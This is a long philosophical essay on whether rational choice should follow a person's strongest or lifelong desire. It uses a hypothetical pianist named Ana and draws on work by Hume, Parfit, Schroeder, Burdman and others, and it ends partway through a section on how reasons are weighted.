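# Strongest and Lifelong Desires as a Basis for Rational Choice, and How to Model Preferences

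## Desires, preferences and reasons for choosing

People facing a hard choice often try to settle it by asking what they want most, or what they have always wanted. Philosophers have argued for centuries over whether wanting something is any reason to pursue it, and economists and decision theorists build their models of rational choice on what people prefer. These scholars use "want", "prefer" and "reason" in narrower senses than people do in conversation. The differences matter because "do what you most want" means different things depending on whether "want" refers to a craving, a considered ranking or a pattern of behaviour.

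Suppose Ana is 30 and comes from a family of musicians who expected her to become one too. She has wanted to be a concert pianist since she was six. Now she wants, far more intensely, to move abroad with her partner, which would end that career. Her strongest desire conflicts with her lifelong one, which her upbringing did much to shape.

### Desire, preference and choice

A desire is a state of wanting something to be the case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) begins with Nora, who wants tea. She will typically make herself a cup, feel an urge for one if she can't, enjoy the thought of it, keep returning to that thought, and judge that tea seems like a good idea. Philosophers disagree about which of these effects makes her state a desire. The most widely held theory is that it is the first, and that to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes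 will probably bring it about.

That definition seems too broad. Dennis Stampe imagined a tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will make him double-fault. His nerves may dispose him to serve that way, yet he doesn't want to double-fault. Christoph Fehige (2001), in *Instrumentalism*, explains desire in terms of feeling instead. Roughly, something is dear to a person if she would be pleased on picturing it fully. Other philosophers identify desires with appearances of goodness, or require only enough of the features that Nora shows. The choice between these theories affects what it means for one desire to be stronger than another.

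Most people would agree that a person keeps a desire while she thinks about something else. Fehige's example is a plumber who is fixing a dripping tap and not thinking of his children, though they are still dear to him. Philosophers call a desire "occurrent" while it is active in the mind and "standing" while it isn't, though some hold that a standing desire is only a disposition to form desires. Ana has wanted the piano career for twenty-four years, and it has been a standing desire for most of that time. If she compares her two desires by how often each comes to mind, the older one may rank lower for reasons that have little to do with how much she cares about music.

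On most accounts, wanting something also differs from judging it good. Ana may judge the concert career the better life and still have a stronger desire to leave. It is hard to see how she could if desiring something is simply believing it good, a view Socrates perhaps held. Graham Oddie, who takes desires to be appearances of goodness, allows that a person can coherently believe one course best without wanting to take it, though he sees a tension in doing so.

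A preference, unlike a desire, is always comparative. Ana can want the piano, the move and a dog without ever having ranked them, whereas to prefer is to put one thing above another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) separates preference on this ground from notions that evaluate a single item. In everyday speech the word covers more than that. Daniel Hausman (2012), in *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons*, finds four uses:

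- *Enjoyment.* His mother prefers yellow roses to red ones because she enjoys them more.
- *Comparative evaluation.* A politician prefers one policy because she judges it better, either in some respect or in every respect she thinks relevant.
- *Favouring.* An employer who gives preference to some group of applicants improves their chances, whatever he feels about them.
- *Choice.* A waiter who asks whether Jill would prefer the soup or the salad only wants to know which she will have.

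Hausman argues that preferences in economics mostly are, and should be, total comparative evaluations, which rank options by every consideration the person judges relevant. This sense of preference is also the relevant one for a decision like Ana's, and it makes "act on your preference" rather useless advice for her, because she doesn't have a total evaluation yet. She is trying to reach one, and her two desires are among the things she has to consider.

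Some economists hoped to avoid treating preferences as mental states. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences in terms of choice, so that preferring the soup would just mean choosing it. The proposal was very influential at the time, but economists have largely not followed it. One difficulty is that people have preferences about things they cannot choose. Anyone who holds a lottery ticket prefers winning to losing, but she cannot choose to win. People can also choose something they do not prefer. Ana might sign next season's recital contract to avoid a scene with her mother, while still thinking that the move would be better.

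Desires also differ in what they are for. David Schmidtz, in *Choosing Ends*, gives the example of a two-mile run. He may want to run for its own sake, which makes the desire intrinsic (he calls its object a "final end"). He may want to run in order to be healthy, which makes the desire instrumental. Or he may want some aerobic exercise, and running two miles is a way of exercising rather than exactly a means to it. One desire can be of several kinds at once. Ana could want to be a pianist partly because she loves playing and partly to win her parents' approval. The mixture matters for her decision because, to the extent that she wants the career for the approval, she would lose interest in it if she could get the approval some other way.

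### Reasons that explain and reasons that justify

The word "reason" is also ambiguous. In *Desire-Based Theories of Reasons, Pleasure, and Welfare*, Chris Heathwood describes an exasperated parent who hits his child for spilling her milk. The spilt milk was his reason in the sense that it motivated him, and it explains what he did without justifying it. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an act, and a person can have one without acting on it. Heathwood points out that someone's father may have good reason to stop taking his arthritis medication but keep taking it.

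The same fact can be both a normative reason, which counts in favour of an action, and a motivating reason, which moves someone to act. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016), the fact that a sugar tax will reduce child obesity may count in favour of the tax and also move a Chancellor to introduce it. A corrupt Chancellor might introduce the same tax to help her husband's low-sugar drinks company, but helping the company gives her, as Chancellor, no normative reason to introduce it.

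There are also facts that explain an act even though the person did not act on them and they do not count in its favour. An earlier version of the *Reasons for Action* entry illustrates this with Othello. He is moved to kill Desdemona by her supposed infidelity. The fact that he believes she was unfaithful explains the killing, but nothing justifies it. Ana's upbringing seems to be another such fact. Her parents' expectations help to explain why she practises every day, but when she sits down to play she is probably thinking about the Schubert.

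Normative reasons can conflict. For example, someone may have a reason to tell a joke because it is funny and a reason not to because it will embarrass someone else. Philosophers call such reasons *pro tanto*, meaning that each counts to some extent but another may outweigh it. If Ana's desires give her reasons at all, those reasons are presumably *pro tanto*, so she needs to know how much each one weighs.

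### The instrumental picture

Instrumentalism is a simple and very influential account of rational choice. Fehige defines it as the doctrine that people can choose means to their ends more or less rationally, while the ends themselves are neither rational nor irrational. Bertrand Russell expressed this view in 1954 when he wrote that reason "has nothing whatever to do with the choice of ends."

Philosophers usually trace the idea to David Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). In the section "Of the influencing motives of the will", Hume wrote that "reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions." His argument has two parts, the first of which concerns motivation. Reasoning discovers truths, including truths about what causes what, but learning that one thing causes another doesn't move someone who is indifferent to both. Only an impulse can oppose an impulse, and reason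 alone supplies none, so what people describe as a struggle between reason and passion is really between two passions.

Hume also thought that a passion can't conflict with the truth because, unlike a belief, it doesn't represent the world as being some way. In this respect, having a passion is like being thirsty or more than five foot high. He allowed that a passion could be called unreasonable only if it rests on a false supposition about what exists, or if the person chooses means that won't achieve her end. Even then, strictly speaking, the fault lies in the judgement. A man who longs for a fruit because he thinks it delicious will stop longing for it once someone convinces him that it isn't. If someone has made no such mistake, Hume thought, it isn't contrary to reason for him to "prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger".

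Now suppose that Ana has her facts right. She knows that the move will end her career and roughly what life abroad will be like, and she has no illusions about the concert circuit. Neither of Hume's two faults applies to her, whichever way she goes. Hume says that where a passion involves no false supposition and no insufficient means, the understanding "can neither justify nor condemn it". Both of Ana's desires therefore escape criticism, but this gives neither of them any authority, so Hume does not license her to follow the stronger one.

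Hume did notice conflicts like Ana's. He observed that a passion that has become "a settled principle of action" commonly stops producing noticeable agitation, because everything else has given way to it. He therefore distinguished a calm passion from a weak one, and a violent passion from a strong one. Ana's attachment to the piano could be calm in this way, so her turmoil over her partner may not mean that she cares less about music. Hume called the prevalence of calm passions over violent ones "strength of mind" and counted it a virtue. But he said only that which passion wins depends on the person's character or present disposition, which might help predict what Ana will do but doesn't give her the advice she wants.

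Decision theorists can say a good deal about whether preferences are consistent, and they can represent a suitable set of preferences with numbers, using a utility function. But they need Ana's preferences first. She may have a ranking of the two lives that she hasn't discovered, in which case more reflection will reveal it. Her ranking may instead be incomplete, with several ways to complete it and nothing yet to determine which she will arrive at. Or she may be unable to compare the two lives at all, like someone trying to rank the destruction of the pyramids at Giza against the extinction of the giant panda, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences.

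Schmidtz thinks that instrumentalists are too quick to conclude that people can't choose final ends rationally. His example is Kate, a teenager who doesn't know what she wants to do with her life but badly wants to settle on something. She chooses surgery, partly to resolve the uncertainty, and in time comes to pursue it for its own sake. She could choose this final end rationally because choosing it served a further end she had at the time, that of having a settled career, even though she doesn't now operate on people in order to have one.

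This improves on the simple picture, but it fits Kate better than Ana. Ana already has two final ends, and a wish for a settled life would not help her choose between them. She also did not choose the piano at six the way Kate chose surgery. Schmidtz argues that a person needs no reason to adopt an end she simply finds herself with, such as survival or being good at what she does, but does need a reason to reject it. It is much less clear whether this applies to a career that a family had in mind for a small child.

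### Where reasons come from

Hume wrote about what moves people and what reason can criticise. Most of the modern debate is about normative reasons, and philosophers disagree about where these reasons come from.

Subjectivists hold that all of a person's reasons for acting depend on what she wants, or on what she would want under certain conditions, such as having full information. Heathwood counts Richard Brandt, Bernard Williams, Michael Smith and Mark Schroeder among the defenders of this view, also called the Humean theory of reasons. In *Internal and external reasons* (1979), Williams stated the simplest version, on which a person has a reason to do something if and only if doing it will serve one of her desires. He called it "sub-Humean" because Hume's own views were more complex.

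Objectivists hold that reasons come from features of the things people could want or do, whether or not anyone wants them. On this view, a bystander has a reason to pull a drowning child out of a shallow pond even if he doesn't care about the child and nobody could make him care. Warren Quinn, Jonathan Dancy and Derek Parfit defend versions of objectivism.

Ruth Chang advocates the hybrid view, on which reasons have both sources. T. M. Scanlon and Joseph Raz are broadly objectivist, but leave open the possibility that desires provide reasons in a few special cases, which Scanlon calls "rather trivial".

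None of these is a theory of what is good for a person. Eric Wiland (2015) points out in *Reasons for action* that a person's wellbeing, desires and motives differ in important ways, and what would be good for Ana is a separate question from what she has reason to do. In the pond case, the reason to save the child has nothing to do with the rescuer's own good. Parfit gives the reverse case of a smoker who doesn't care about her further future, and still wouldn't after informed reflection. Lung cancer would plainly be bad for her and would frustrate many desires that she would have by then. Yet Parfit argues that she has no reason now to stop smoking on a theory that derives reasons from present desires. David Sobel objects that subjectivists are entitled to count future desires too. Heathwood's own thesis is that someone can consistently believe both that getting what she wants is what makes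 her life go well and that her present desires never give her reasons. So even if Ana became certain that she would be happier abroad, she would still have to ask what else counts, such as a promise to her orchestra or the worth of the music.

Her case leaves three questions open. If her desire to leave is stronger than her desire to stay, does that give her any reason to favor it? Does she have a reason to favor the older desire because she has held it for so long and built so much around it? And once she learns that a desire came from her parents' hopes, or from a year of being in love, does she still have as much reason to act on it as she did before?

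## What makes one desire stronger than another

If intensity is what makes a desire strong, Ana's desire to move abroad is stronger than her desire to be a concert pianist, because it is far more intense. Philosophers have proposed several other measures of strength, and on some of them her desire to be a pianist is stronger. The choice of measure matters to anyone who accepts proportionalism, the view that stronger desires give weightier reasons, and to anyone who just wants to do what she wants most.

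In *Dimensions of Desire Strength*, Burdman (2025) discusses five measures: how intensely a desire feels, how highly the person values its object, how powerfully it moves her to act, how well it persists, and how often it recurs. He argues that people mean each of these at different times when they call a desire strong, and that none of them is the real measure. He limits the claim to intrinsic desires.

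### Felt intensity

The best examples for this measure are hunger, thirst and sexual desire, which come with a sense of urgency that varies in degree. But many other desires have no obvious feel. Someone who crosses the street to buy groceries presumably wants to cross it, but it isn't clear that wanting to cross feels like anything.

Burdman also describes cases in which the more intense desire seems to be the weaker one. For example, a psychiatrist feels sexually attracted to a patient but thinks that acting on the attraction would be wrong and could damage her career. The attraction may be the most vivid thing she feels in that moment, but her desires to do right and to keep her career could easily be stronger.

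He also gives an example from his own life. He wants to see his daughter again about as much as he wants anything. If he came to believe he might not, he would be desperate and hardly able to think about anything else. In fact he feels confident that he will, and the desire stays in the background while he works on his paper. The two situations differ in what he believes, and it would be odd to say he wants to see her less because he expects to see her.

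Burdman cites a similar effect in smokers. In a 1998 experiment, Juliano and Brandon led some smokers to believe they could have a cigarette shortly, and these smokers reported more craving. Burdman thinks the expectation made the desire more pressing without making it stronger. Reports of craving alone can't establish this, since the smokers would have reported the same thing if they had come to want a cigarette more.

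Perhaps the relevant feelings are the ones a person would have if she got what she wants, or learned that she won't. This gives the right answer about the daughter. It also explains how someone can discover from her joy at a promotion that she had badly wanted it, after months of telling herself that she didn't care. But a depressed friend may be unable to feel any joy at your promotion, even though he hasn't stopped wanting you to do well.

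These feelings are also hard to compare. In *The verdictive organization of desire*, Baker (2017) points out that satisfaction can take the form of relief, pride, sensual pleasure or intellectual clarity. Someone can tell that her pride in finishing a first marathon is more intense than her pleasure in a mediocre sitcom. It is much harder to say what it would be like for her loneliness to be slightly more intense than her mild excitement. Baker concludes that when two different feelings are close in intensity, there is often no fact about which is more intense.

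Research on addiction raises a further problem for measures that rely on pleasure. Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge's incentive-sensitization theory, which they proposed in 1993 and revisited in a 2025 review, assigns wanting a drug and liking it to different brain circuits. If they are right, someone could want a drug more and more without enjoying it more. *On Strength of Desires*, an abstract for the 2026 meeting of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, uses this separation to reject the view that desires are dispositions to feel pleasure. Baker's more everyday example is a tired person who keeps checking his email although it brings him no satisfaction. But the theory is about addiction, and it leaves open how far wanting and liking separate in desires such as the wish for a musical career.

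### Evaluation

Burdman suggests that if desiring something is at least partly believing it good, then a desire may be as strong as the person's commitment to that belief. That doesn't seem quite right, because someone can be certain that soup would be good without wanting it very much. A defender of the view would do better to say that a desire's strength depends on how good the person believes the thing to be.

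People don't always want things in proportion to how good they think those things are. Baker cares far more about philosophy than about physics or sculpture, though he doesn't think it is more worthwhile. Parents care most about their own children without believing they are more valuable than other children. Michael Stocker described a more extreme case, in which a depressed man thinks he deserves nothing good and strongly wants bad things to happen to him.

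Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder's reward theory of desire avoids these cases because it doesn't require a judgement. On their theory, to want something for its own sake is to treat it as a reward in a technical sense. The person's representation of the thing helps to produce signals in the brain's reward system, and these signals drive a kind of learning that reinforces some patterns of behaviour over others. A strong desire makes its object a large reward. Stocker's depressed man could then judge misfortune to be bad while his reward system responds to it as a reward.

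The theory seems to have the surprising implication that nobody is ever conscious of a desire, since people aren't aware of their reward signals. *On Strength of Desires* objects that reward also shapes habits and conditioned responses, which may involve no representation of the thing that serves as the reward. Some experiments test for this by making a reward worthless after training and checking whether the animal still works for it. Burdman accepts that the power to shape learning is one thing people could mean by "strength", but he denies that it is the essence of strength.

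### Power to move action

The most widely held theory is that desires are dispositions to act. If so, the stronger desire is presumably the one with more power to move the person. Burdman adopts a version of this measure from Alfred Mele, in which a motivation's strength lies in how it helps cause the person to try to get what they want. This measure gives the right result for the psychiatrist if she is in fact more inclined to keep her distance.

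A powerful desire can lose to a more powerful one. If lightning left a man permanently unable to attempt anything, there would still be a fact about which of his desires was stronger at the time. So we can't simply measure a desire's strength by behaviour, which is a problem for anyone who tries to infer desires from choices. It also isn't clear that people must act on their strongest motivation. Mele (2013), in *Self-control, motivational strength, and exposure therapy*, asks whether people can resist, for a significant time, a motivation that stays strongest throughout. He compares his own theory with Chandra Sripada's, which gives a different answer.

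Some strong desires also hardly move anyone. A mathematician may want a conjecture to be true but can't make it true. Most people want world peace and do very little to promote it. One could restrict the measure to desires to act, as Mele does, but these can also lack force. Mariqueo-Russell (2023), in *Desire and motivation in desire theories of well-being*, argues that severe depression often suppresses the motivational force of people's desires, leaving them unmotivated to pursue things they still want. Some self-sacrifice would be the reverse, with an altruistic desire moving someone more than their stronger desires do.

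The depression case seems more convincing than the self-sacrifice case. Mariqueo-Russell defends the theory that a life goes well to the extent that the person's desires are fulfilled, and that theory needs some way to count self-sacrifice as a loss. A reader who doesn't hold the theory could just say that the parent who dies for her child wanted the child to live more than she wanted anything else.

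Motivation still matters. Baker imagines two people who would be equally happy to find their offices clean, but only one of them is at all inclined to do the cleaning. He thinks that person obviously wants a clean office more. He then supposes that the lazy one wants another cup of coffee. She would barely enjoy it, but she goes out in the rain to get it. Baker has no clear intuition about whether she wants the coffee more than the clean office, and he suspects that feeling and motivation don't add up on a common scale.

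### Persistence and recurrence

Feelings and motivation usually measure a desire's strength at a particular moment. Suppose a pregnant woman who doesn't normally like strawberries suddenly craves them. She may feel the desire intensely and go straight to the shop, even though she has no lasting disposition to want strawberries. Burdman argues that a standing desire, such as Ana's desire for the piano career, can be strong in two further ways.

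One measure of a desire's strength is persistence. If someone has wanted a certain career for years, that is evidence of a strong desire, because we would expect her to have dropped a weak one fairly easily. Burdman adds that a persistent desire must also survive things that could discourage it. Professional athletes go on wanting to compete despite strict diets, stress and hours of daily training, and many people with addictions go on wanting a drug that they know is harming them. Duration alone would be a poor measure, since someone might want to see the northern lights for forty years but never enough to look up the price of a flight.

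If persistence is a kind of strength, "strongest" and "lifelong" overlap. Ana's desire for the piano could count as strong because it has lasted since she was six. But her parents wanted her to play, so the desire may have met little resistance until the past year, which could be the first serious test of its persistence.

The other is recurrence, or how often a standing desire becomes active. Burdman describes Renata, a teenager who wants an electric guitar. She thinks about it several times a day, compares models, plans how to get the money and has trouble thinking about anything else. These seem to be signs of a strong desire, whatever its strength on the other measures.

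Burdman's main evidence that desires can recur often without being intense comes from addiction. Most studies of craving ask people to rate their own cravings, often without defining "strong". Burdman assumes that many of them report how intense the craving feels. Yet, as Sripada has noted, the average ratings in these studies rarely come near the top of the scale. People with addictions can also typically resist any one craving, and the difficulty seems to be that they have so many. Some instruments, including the Penn Alcohol Craving Scale and the Alcohol Craving Experience questionnaire, therefore measure how often cravings occur as well as how intense they are. This only weakly supports treating frequency as a form of strength, since researchers could have good clinical reasons to ask about it either way.

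How often a desire comes to mind fails as a general measure of its strength, for much the same reason that intensity does. A father who is sure of seeing his daughter may go all morning without thinking about it but think about lunch three times, even though he wants to see her more than he wants lunch.

### Ranking Ana's desires

The measures disagree about Ana too, once her story has a little more detail.

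| Measure | Ana's situation | Stronger desire |
|---|---|---|
| Felt intensity | The thought of her partner leaving without her makes her frantic, while her feelings about music are calm | The move |
| Explicit judgement | She thinks the concert career would be the better life | The piano |
| Reward | Within a few months she has rearranged her days around her partner's calls | Probably the move |
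| Power to move action | She practises for four hours a day and hasn't applied for a visa | The piano |
| Persistence | She has wanted the career for twenty-four years and the move for one | The piano |
| Recurrence | She thinks about the move every hour and about her career mostly at the keyboard | The move |

Counting the rows wouldn't help her, because the count depends on how finely one divides the measures. Some entries are also open to dispute. *On Strength of Desires* holds that only goal-directed action involves desires, which excludes reflexes, conditioned responses and habits. After twenty-four years, some of Ana's practising is surely habit, and that part is weak evidence of what she wants.

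Burdman thinks Ana can choose a measure only on pragmatic grounds. Someone who wants to predict whether she will get on the plane should probably look at what moves her to act, while a friend who wonders why she is so distracted should look at how often a desire recurs. He allows that the dimensions may influence one another and that there may be more of them. He answers the objection that this leaves no clear concept of strength by suggesting that desires may be multidimensional, as many theorists now think emotions are.

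His argument is in some tension with his conclusion. He argues that the father's and the smokers' desires stay equally strong while their feelings change. But if felt intensity is a dimension of strength, these desires do become stronger in one respect. The cases still show that the dimensions can vary separately, which may be all he needs. They don't show that feelings fail to track "desire strength itself", because on his view no such single thing exists.

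### Alternatives to pluralism

*On Strength of Desires* proposes measuring a desire's strength solely by its power to influence attention. It argues partly by elimination, rejecting theories that tie desire to pleasure, behaviour or reward. It then argues that a desire must direct attention to certain stimuli in order to cause actions that beliefs can guide. On this view, a strong desire can have no power over action, for instance because a belief or the person's circumstances block it. The abstract also claims that attention better explains cravings that seem irresistible.

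The father seems to be a counterexample, since his desire to see his daughter hardly affects his attention while he writes. A defender can reply that the desire still has power over his attention, since bad news about his daughter would draw it at once. But an injury to Ana's hand would presumably bring her desire to play to the front of her attention too. To rank her two desires by their power over attention, one would have to decide which circumstances count, which is again the pragmatic choice that Burdman describes.

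Two conflicting desires may also have no ranking at all, even on a single measure and without any vagueness. Describing a desire's capacity to motivate might take two numbers, neither of which is its strength. One could measure how much opposition the desire can overcome, and the other how much opposition is needed to overcome it. Suppose that a woman gives up an expensive holiday to donate to earthquake relief. After the next earthquake, she cares just as much but goes on a cheap holiday instead, and feels no struggle about it. Her desire to help can overcome a strong opposing desire, yet a weak one is enough to overcome it, so calling it either stronger or weaker than her desire for a holiday would be misleading.

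This is different from a tie, where a small addition to either desire should make it the stronger one. In the earthquake case, a slightly better holiday might make no difference. *Equal Desires and Self-Control* argues that two desires can be exactly equal in strength, and uses this to explain how someone can resist a desire that is as strong as any she has while still doing what she most wants.

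Baker agrees that what a person most wants is often indeterminate, and he thinks this is especially likely with large decisions, such as which career to pursue or whether to have children. But these are the decisions that lead people to ask themselves what they want, and it would be strange if that question had no answer when they most need one. He proposes that the person's own judgement can help make one desire stronger than another.

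He compares this to a court ruling. If a law bans vehicles from a park, it may be indeterminate whether the ban covers skateboards. A judge who rules that it does may intend only to report what the law says. But police, lawyers and other judges then act on the ruling, which helps to make it true. Similarly, if Ana concludes that she wants the career more, she will tend to plan around it and use her willpower to pursue it. Such dispositions are part of having a strong desire, so her belief can help to make itself true. Baker doesn't think that these judgements are infallible. If one desire is already clearly stronger, a judgement that it isn't is false, at least at first. A person may also fail to act on her judgement out of weakness of will. Even after the judgement, it may remain partly indeterminate which desire is stronger, because the judgement might not change how either desire feels.

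His account has an awkward consequence for anyone who knows about it. If Ana studies the table and concludes that neither desire is stronger, she has no evidence that she wants the career more. She therefore can't rationally believe that she does, even though believing it would help make it true. Baker accepts this, but says that people in her position can still form the belief irrationally and gain a more unified set of motives by doing so. He also expects the problem to be rare, since few people have heard that the strength of their desires may be indeterminate.

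## Whether it is rational to act on the strongest desire

Suppose Ana decides, by whatever measure, that her desire to move abroad is stronger than her desire for a concert career. She might conclude that she ought to move. The argument for this conclusion has three premises:

1. All of a person's reasons for acting come from her desires.
2. A stronger desire gives her a weightier reason.
3. It is rational for her to do what she has most reason to do.
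4. So it is rational for her to act on her strongest desire.

Most of the controversy is about the first two premises. But even if all three are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow, because several weaker desires can together outweigh the strongest one, as Parfit (1984) points out in *Reasons and Persons*. Suppose that strengths are numbers, and that Ana's desire to move has a strength of 10, while her desires to give concerts, live near her parents and keep teaching her pupils have strengths of 6, 4 and 3. Staying would fulfil desires with a total strength of 13, so she has more reason to stay, even though her strongest desire is to move. At best, the argument shows that she should do whatever best fulfils her desires taken together, giving more weight to the stronger ones.

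### The present-aim theory

Parfit calls the general form of this view the present-aim theory. According to its simplest version, the instrumental theory, each person has most reason to do whatever would best fulfil her present desires, not counting desires for mere means. According to the deliberative version, she has most reason to do whatever would best fulfil the desires she would have at the time of acting if she knew the relevant facts, thought clearly and was free from distorting influences.

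Parfit defends a critical version, on which some desires are irrational in themselves and others may be rationally required. He imagines a man who cares about his future in the normal way, except that he never cares about pain he will suffer on a future Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain next Wednesday. He has no false beliefs about time or himself, so an instrumental theorist can't fault his preference. Parfit thinks it is irrational, because the fact that the agony will come on a Tuesday is no reason to prefer it.

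On the critical version, irrationality comes in degrees, and a desire that is more open to criticism gives a weaker reason. A critical theorist can also give no weight to desires that a person wishes she didn't have. The theorist can therefore reject the premise that stronger desires always give weightier reasons, while still thinking that most reasons depend on what people now want.

The present-aim theory is easy to confuse with the self-interest theory, on which each person has most reason to do what would make her own life go best. The two often have the same implications, since most people strongly want their lives to go well. But they differ in a case Parfit calls *My Heroic Death*. In it, he chooses to die painfully to save several other people. He knows that this will be worse for him, and that if he let them die he would feel no lasting remorse and would have a life well worth living.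 After thinking clearly about the facts, he still most wants to save them. The self-interest theory implies that his choice is irrational. Parfit replies that his desire to save the others is no less rational than a desire for his own good, so it is hard to see why acting on it would be irrational. He says the same about an artist whose strongest desire is to produce a masterpiece.

The theories also treat time differently. A self-interest theorist gives equal weight to every part of a person's future, while a present-aim theorist appeals only to what she wants now. But what she wants now can include more than her present comfort. Suppose someone is in agony that will end in a minute, and she could stop it at once by pressing a button, but would then suffer fifty more years of agony. She presumably wants to avoid those fifty years now, while she is deciding, so on the present-aim theory she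 has every reason not to press the button.

*My Heroic Death* is a good objection to the self-interest theory, but it does less to support acting on one's strongest desire regardless of what that desire is for. Parfit's hero knows the facts and wants something clearly worth wanting. If he had wanted just as strongly to die for a bet, his choice would look much less rational.

### Which kind of strength?

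The argument also depends on what "stronger" means. The easiest measure to apply is a desire's power to move someone to act. Some philosophers accept the law of desire, the principle that people always do what they most want to do. Donald Davidson gave a careful version, on which someone who wants to do one thing more than another, and believes she is free to do either, will intentionally do the first if she intentionally does either.

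Thomas Reid made the main objection to such principles in 1788. If we define the strongest motive as whichever one a person acts on, the law that people act on their strongest motive is true by definition. Advice to act on one's strongest desire is then useless. Ana will have followed it whether or not she gets on the plane, so nobody could criticise her for failing to follow it.

A defender of the law can avoid this by measuring motivational strength independently of what the person does, as Mele does. The law is then a substantive claim, which would be false if people can resist their strongest motivation. But it would still be unclear why Ana should follow her stronger desire. In *How a Modern-Day Hume Can Reject a Desire Categorically*, Reitsma quotes Christine Korsgaard's observation that a person with a strong impulse can step back from it and ask, "Is this desire really a reason to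 act?" Measuring the impulse's strength wouldn't answer that question.

The law also fits badly with a case that subjectivists usually treat as a paradigm of practical irrationality. Reitsma describes someone who wants an end, rationally believes that an act is the best means to it, sees no overriding reason against the act, and fails to do it. If a desire's strength were just its power to move a person, we would have to say that she didn't want the end so much after all.

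If a desire's strength is measured by how intensely it is felt, the argument for acting on the strongest desire favours cravings. The psychiatrist who feels a vivid attraction to her patient would have more reason to act on it than to protect her career. Burdman's father would have less reason to see his daughter the more confident he became that he would see her. Measuring strength by how often someone thinks about what they desire has similar problems, because the father thinks about lunch more often than about his daughter.

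A person could instead treat her strongest desire as the one whose object she judges most important. This gives more sensible advice, but her reason to act now seems to come from the judgement rather than the desire. Parfit notes that someone's reason for reading a book is usually that the book is witty, or explains why the universe exists, or is worth reading in some other way, and seldom that he wants to read it. Similarly, if Ana thinks the concert career is better because the music is worth a lifetime's work, her reason seems to be the worth of the music. If she is wrong about the music, it's not obvious why being very confident in her mistake should give her a stronger reason.

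Subjectivists can reply that the importance depends on her caring. Harry Frankfurt, for example, holds that a child has value to his mother because she loves him, and that nothing has value in itself. On this view the relevant measure is how much a person cares, but it is hard to say what caring is and why it should count for more than craving.

### Proportionalism

Schroeder (2007), in *Weighting for a Plausible Humean Theory of Reasons*, begins with a case that makes desire-based reasons look very plausible. Ronnie and Bradley are both invited to a party where there will be dancing, which Ronnie loves and Bradley can't stand. The dancing is a reason for Ronnie to go and for Bradley to stay away, and the obvious explanation is that they want different things. Humeans think desires explain every reason in this way.

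If Ronnie's desire to dance were stronger, he would have a weightier reason to go. If there were many other places to dance that night, his reason would be less weighty. These judgements suggest proportionalism, which in its full form holds that a reason's weight depends on both the strength of the desire and how well the act promotes it. The simplest way to make this precise is to multiply the desire's strength by the difference the act makes to the chance of fulfilling it.

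Schroeder's example of three routes home shows how the two factors interact. You want to get home by six and you would also like a scenic drive. The Timely route will get you home by six but is ugly. The Scenic route is pretty but will certainly make you late. The Compromise route is equally pretty and gives you a 50% chance of arriving by six. If your desire to be home by six has a strength of 10 and your desire for scenery a strength of 6, the reasons for each route are:

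| Route | Home by six | Scenery | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timely | 10 × 1 = 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Compromise | 10 × 0.5 = 5 | 6 | 11 |
| Scenic | 0 | 6 | 6 |

You should take Compromise, even though your strongest desire is to be home by six and Timely is certain to fulfil it. More generally, with a chance *p* of being on time, Compromise is better than Timely if your desire for scenery is stronger than (1 − *p*) times your desire to be home by six. As *p* falls, you need to care more about scenery to justify taking Compromise. Schroeder makes the same point about how the reasons vary, though without numbers like these. He adds that even a 1% chance of being on time gives you some reason to prefer Compromise to Scenic.

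### Too many reasons and too few

Proportionalism works well for parties and drives home, but Schroeder thinks it causes serious trouble when a Humean applies it to everything. In his examples, Cousin Lucille wants to be a successful axe-murderer, so she needs to stake out victims and practise her swing. Aunt Margaret wants to recreate a scene from a Martha Stewart catalogue on Mars, so she needs to build a spacecraft in her backyard. Neither woman seems to have any reason to do these things, so critics object that Humeans have to recognise too many reasons. Proportionalism makes this problem much worse, because if Lucille wants to be an axe-murderer above all else, it seems to follow that she ought, all things considered, to stake out her victims.

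Humeans also seem to recognise too few reasons. Schroeder imagines Liz, who doesn't care about morality, other people's approval or other people's pain. If torturing children is wrong, surely she has a reason not to do it. Larry, who left his wife and infant daughter and has never regretted it, surely has a reason to support his daughter. But neither has any obvious desire that would explain such a reason. Some philosophers have accepted that people like Liz and Larry lack these reasons, and have drawn sceptical conclusions about morality. J. L. Mackie concluded that nothing is really wrong, and Gilbert Harman that wrongness is relative to the person. Philippa Foot held that moral requirements can apply to people who have no reason to comply with them, though she later gave up this view.

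Schroeder hopes to explain Liz's reason without giving up the Humean theory. He starts by distinguishing a reason from the conditions that make it a reason. Ronnie's reason for going to the party is that there will be dancing, and his love of dancing is only a background condition. This allows several desires to explain the same reason. For example, Susan wants coffee and wants to talk about her latest idea with other philosophers, who tend to gather where there is coffee. Each desire makes the fact that there is coffee in the lounge a reason for her to go there, so she would keep that reason if she lost one of them.

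Moral reasons might be an extreme case of this, in which any desire would be enough to explain the reason. That requires a very loose standard for what counts as promoting a desire. If a 1% chance of getting home on time counts, then perhaps behaving decently slightly promotes almost anything a person could want. But on proportionalism, Liz's reason not to torture children would then be about as weak as a reason to take a route with a 1% chance of success. Schroeder therefore needs to reject proportionalism if he wants her reason to be a weighty one. He admits that he still has to explain why moral behaviour promotes every desire. This seems hard to do, because it isn't obvious how sparing a child would help Liz satisfy an unrelated desire, such as a desire for a better parking space.

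Schroeder answers that Lucille and Margaret do have reasons, but extremely weak ones. He thinks these sound like no reasons at all because when someone says you have a reason to do something, you naturally assume the reason is worth considering, especially if she doesn't tell you what it is. His example is the claim that you have a reason to eat your car, which sounds false. It sounds slightly less absurd once he explains that the car contains your recommended daily allowance of iron, and less absurd again when he adds that this is about as poor as reasons get.

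The explanation is plausible for the car, but it applies to Lucille only if something other than the strength of her desire determines how much her reason weighs. In *Précis of Slaves of the Passions*, a summary of his book-length defence of the theory, Schroeder (2010) describes the distinction between having a reason and how weighty it is as central to his answer to both objections.

### Schroeder's account of weight

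Schroeder proposes that a reason's weight is, roughly, how much weight a person ought to place on it when deliberating. He then explains what she ought to do in terms of further reasons, including reasons to take a consideration more or less seriously.

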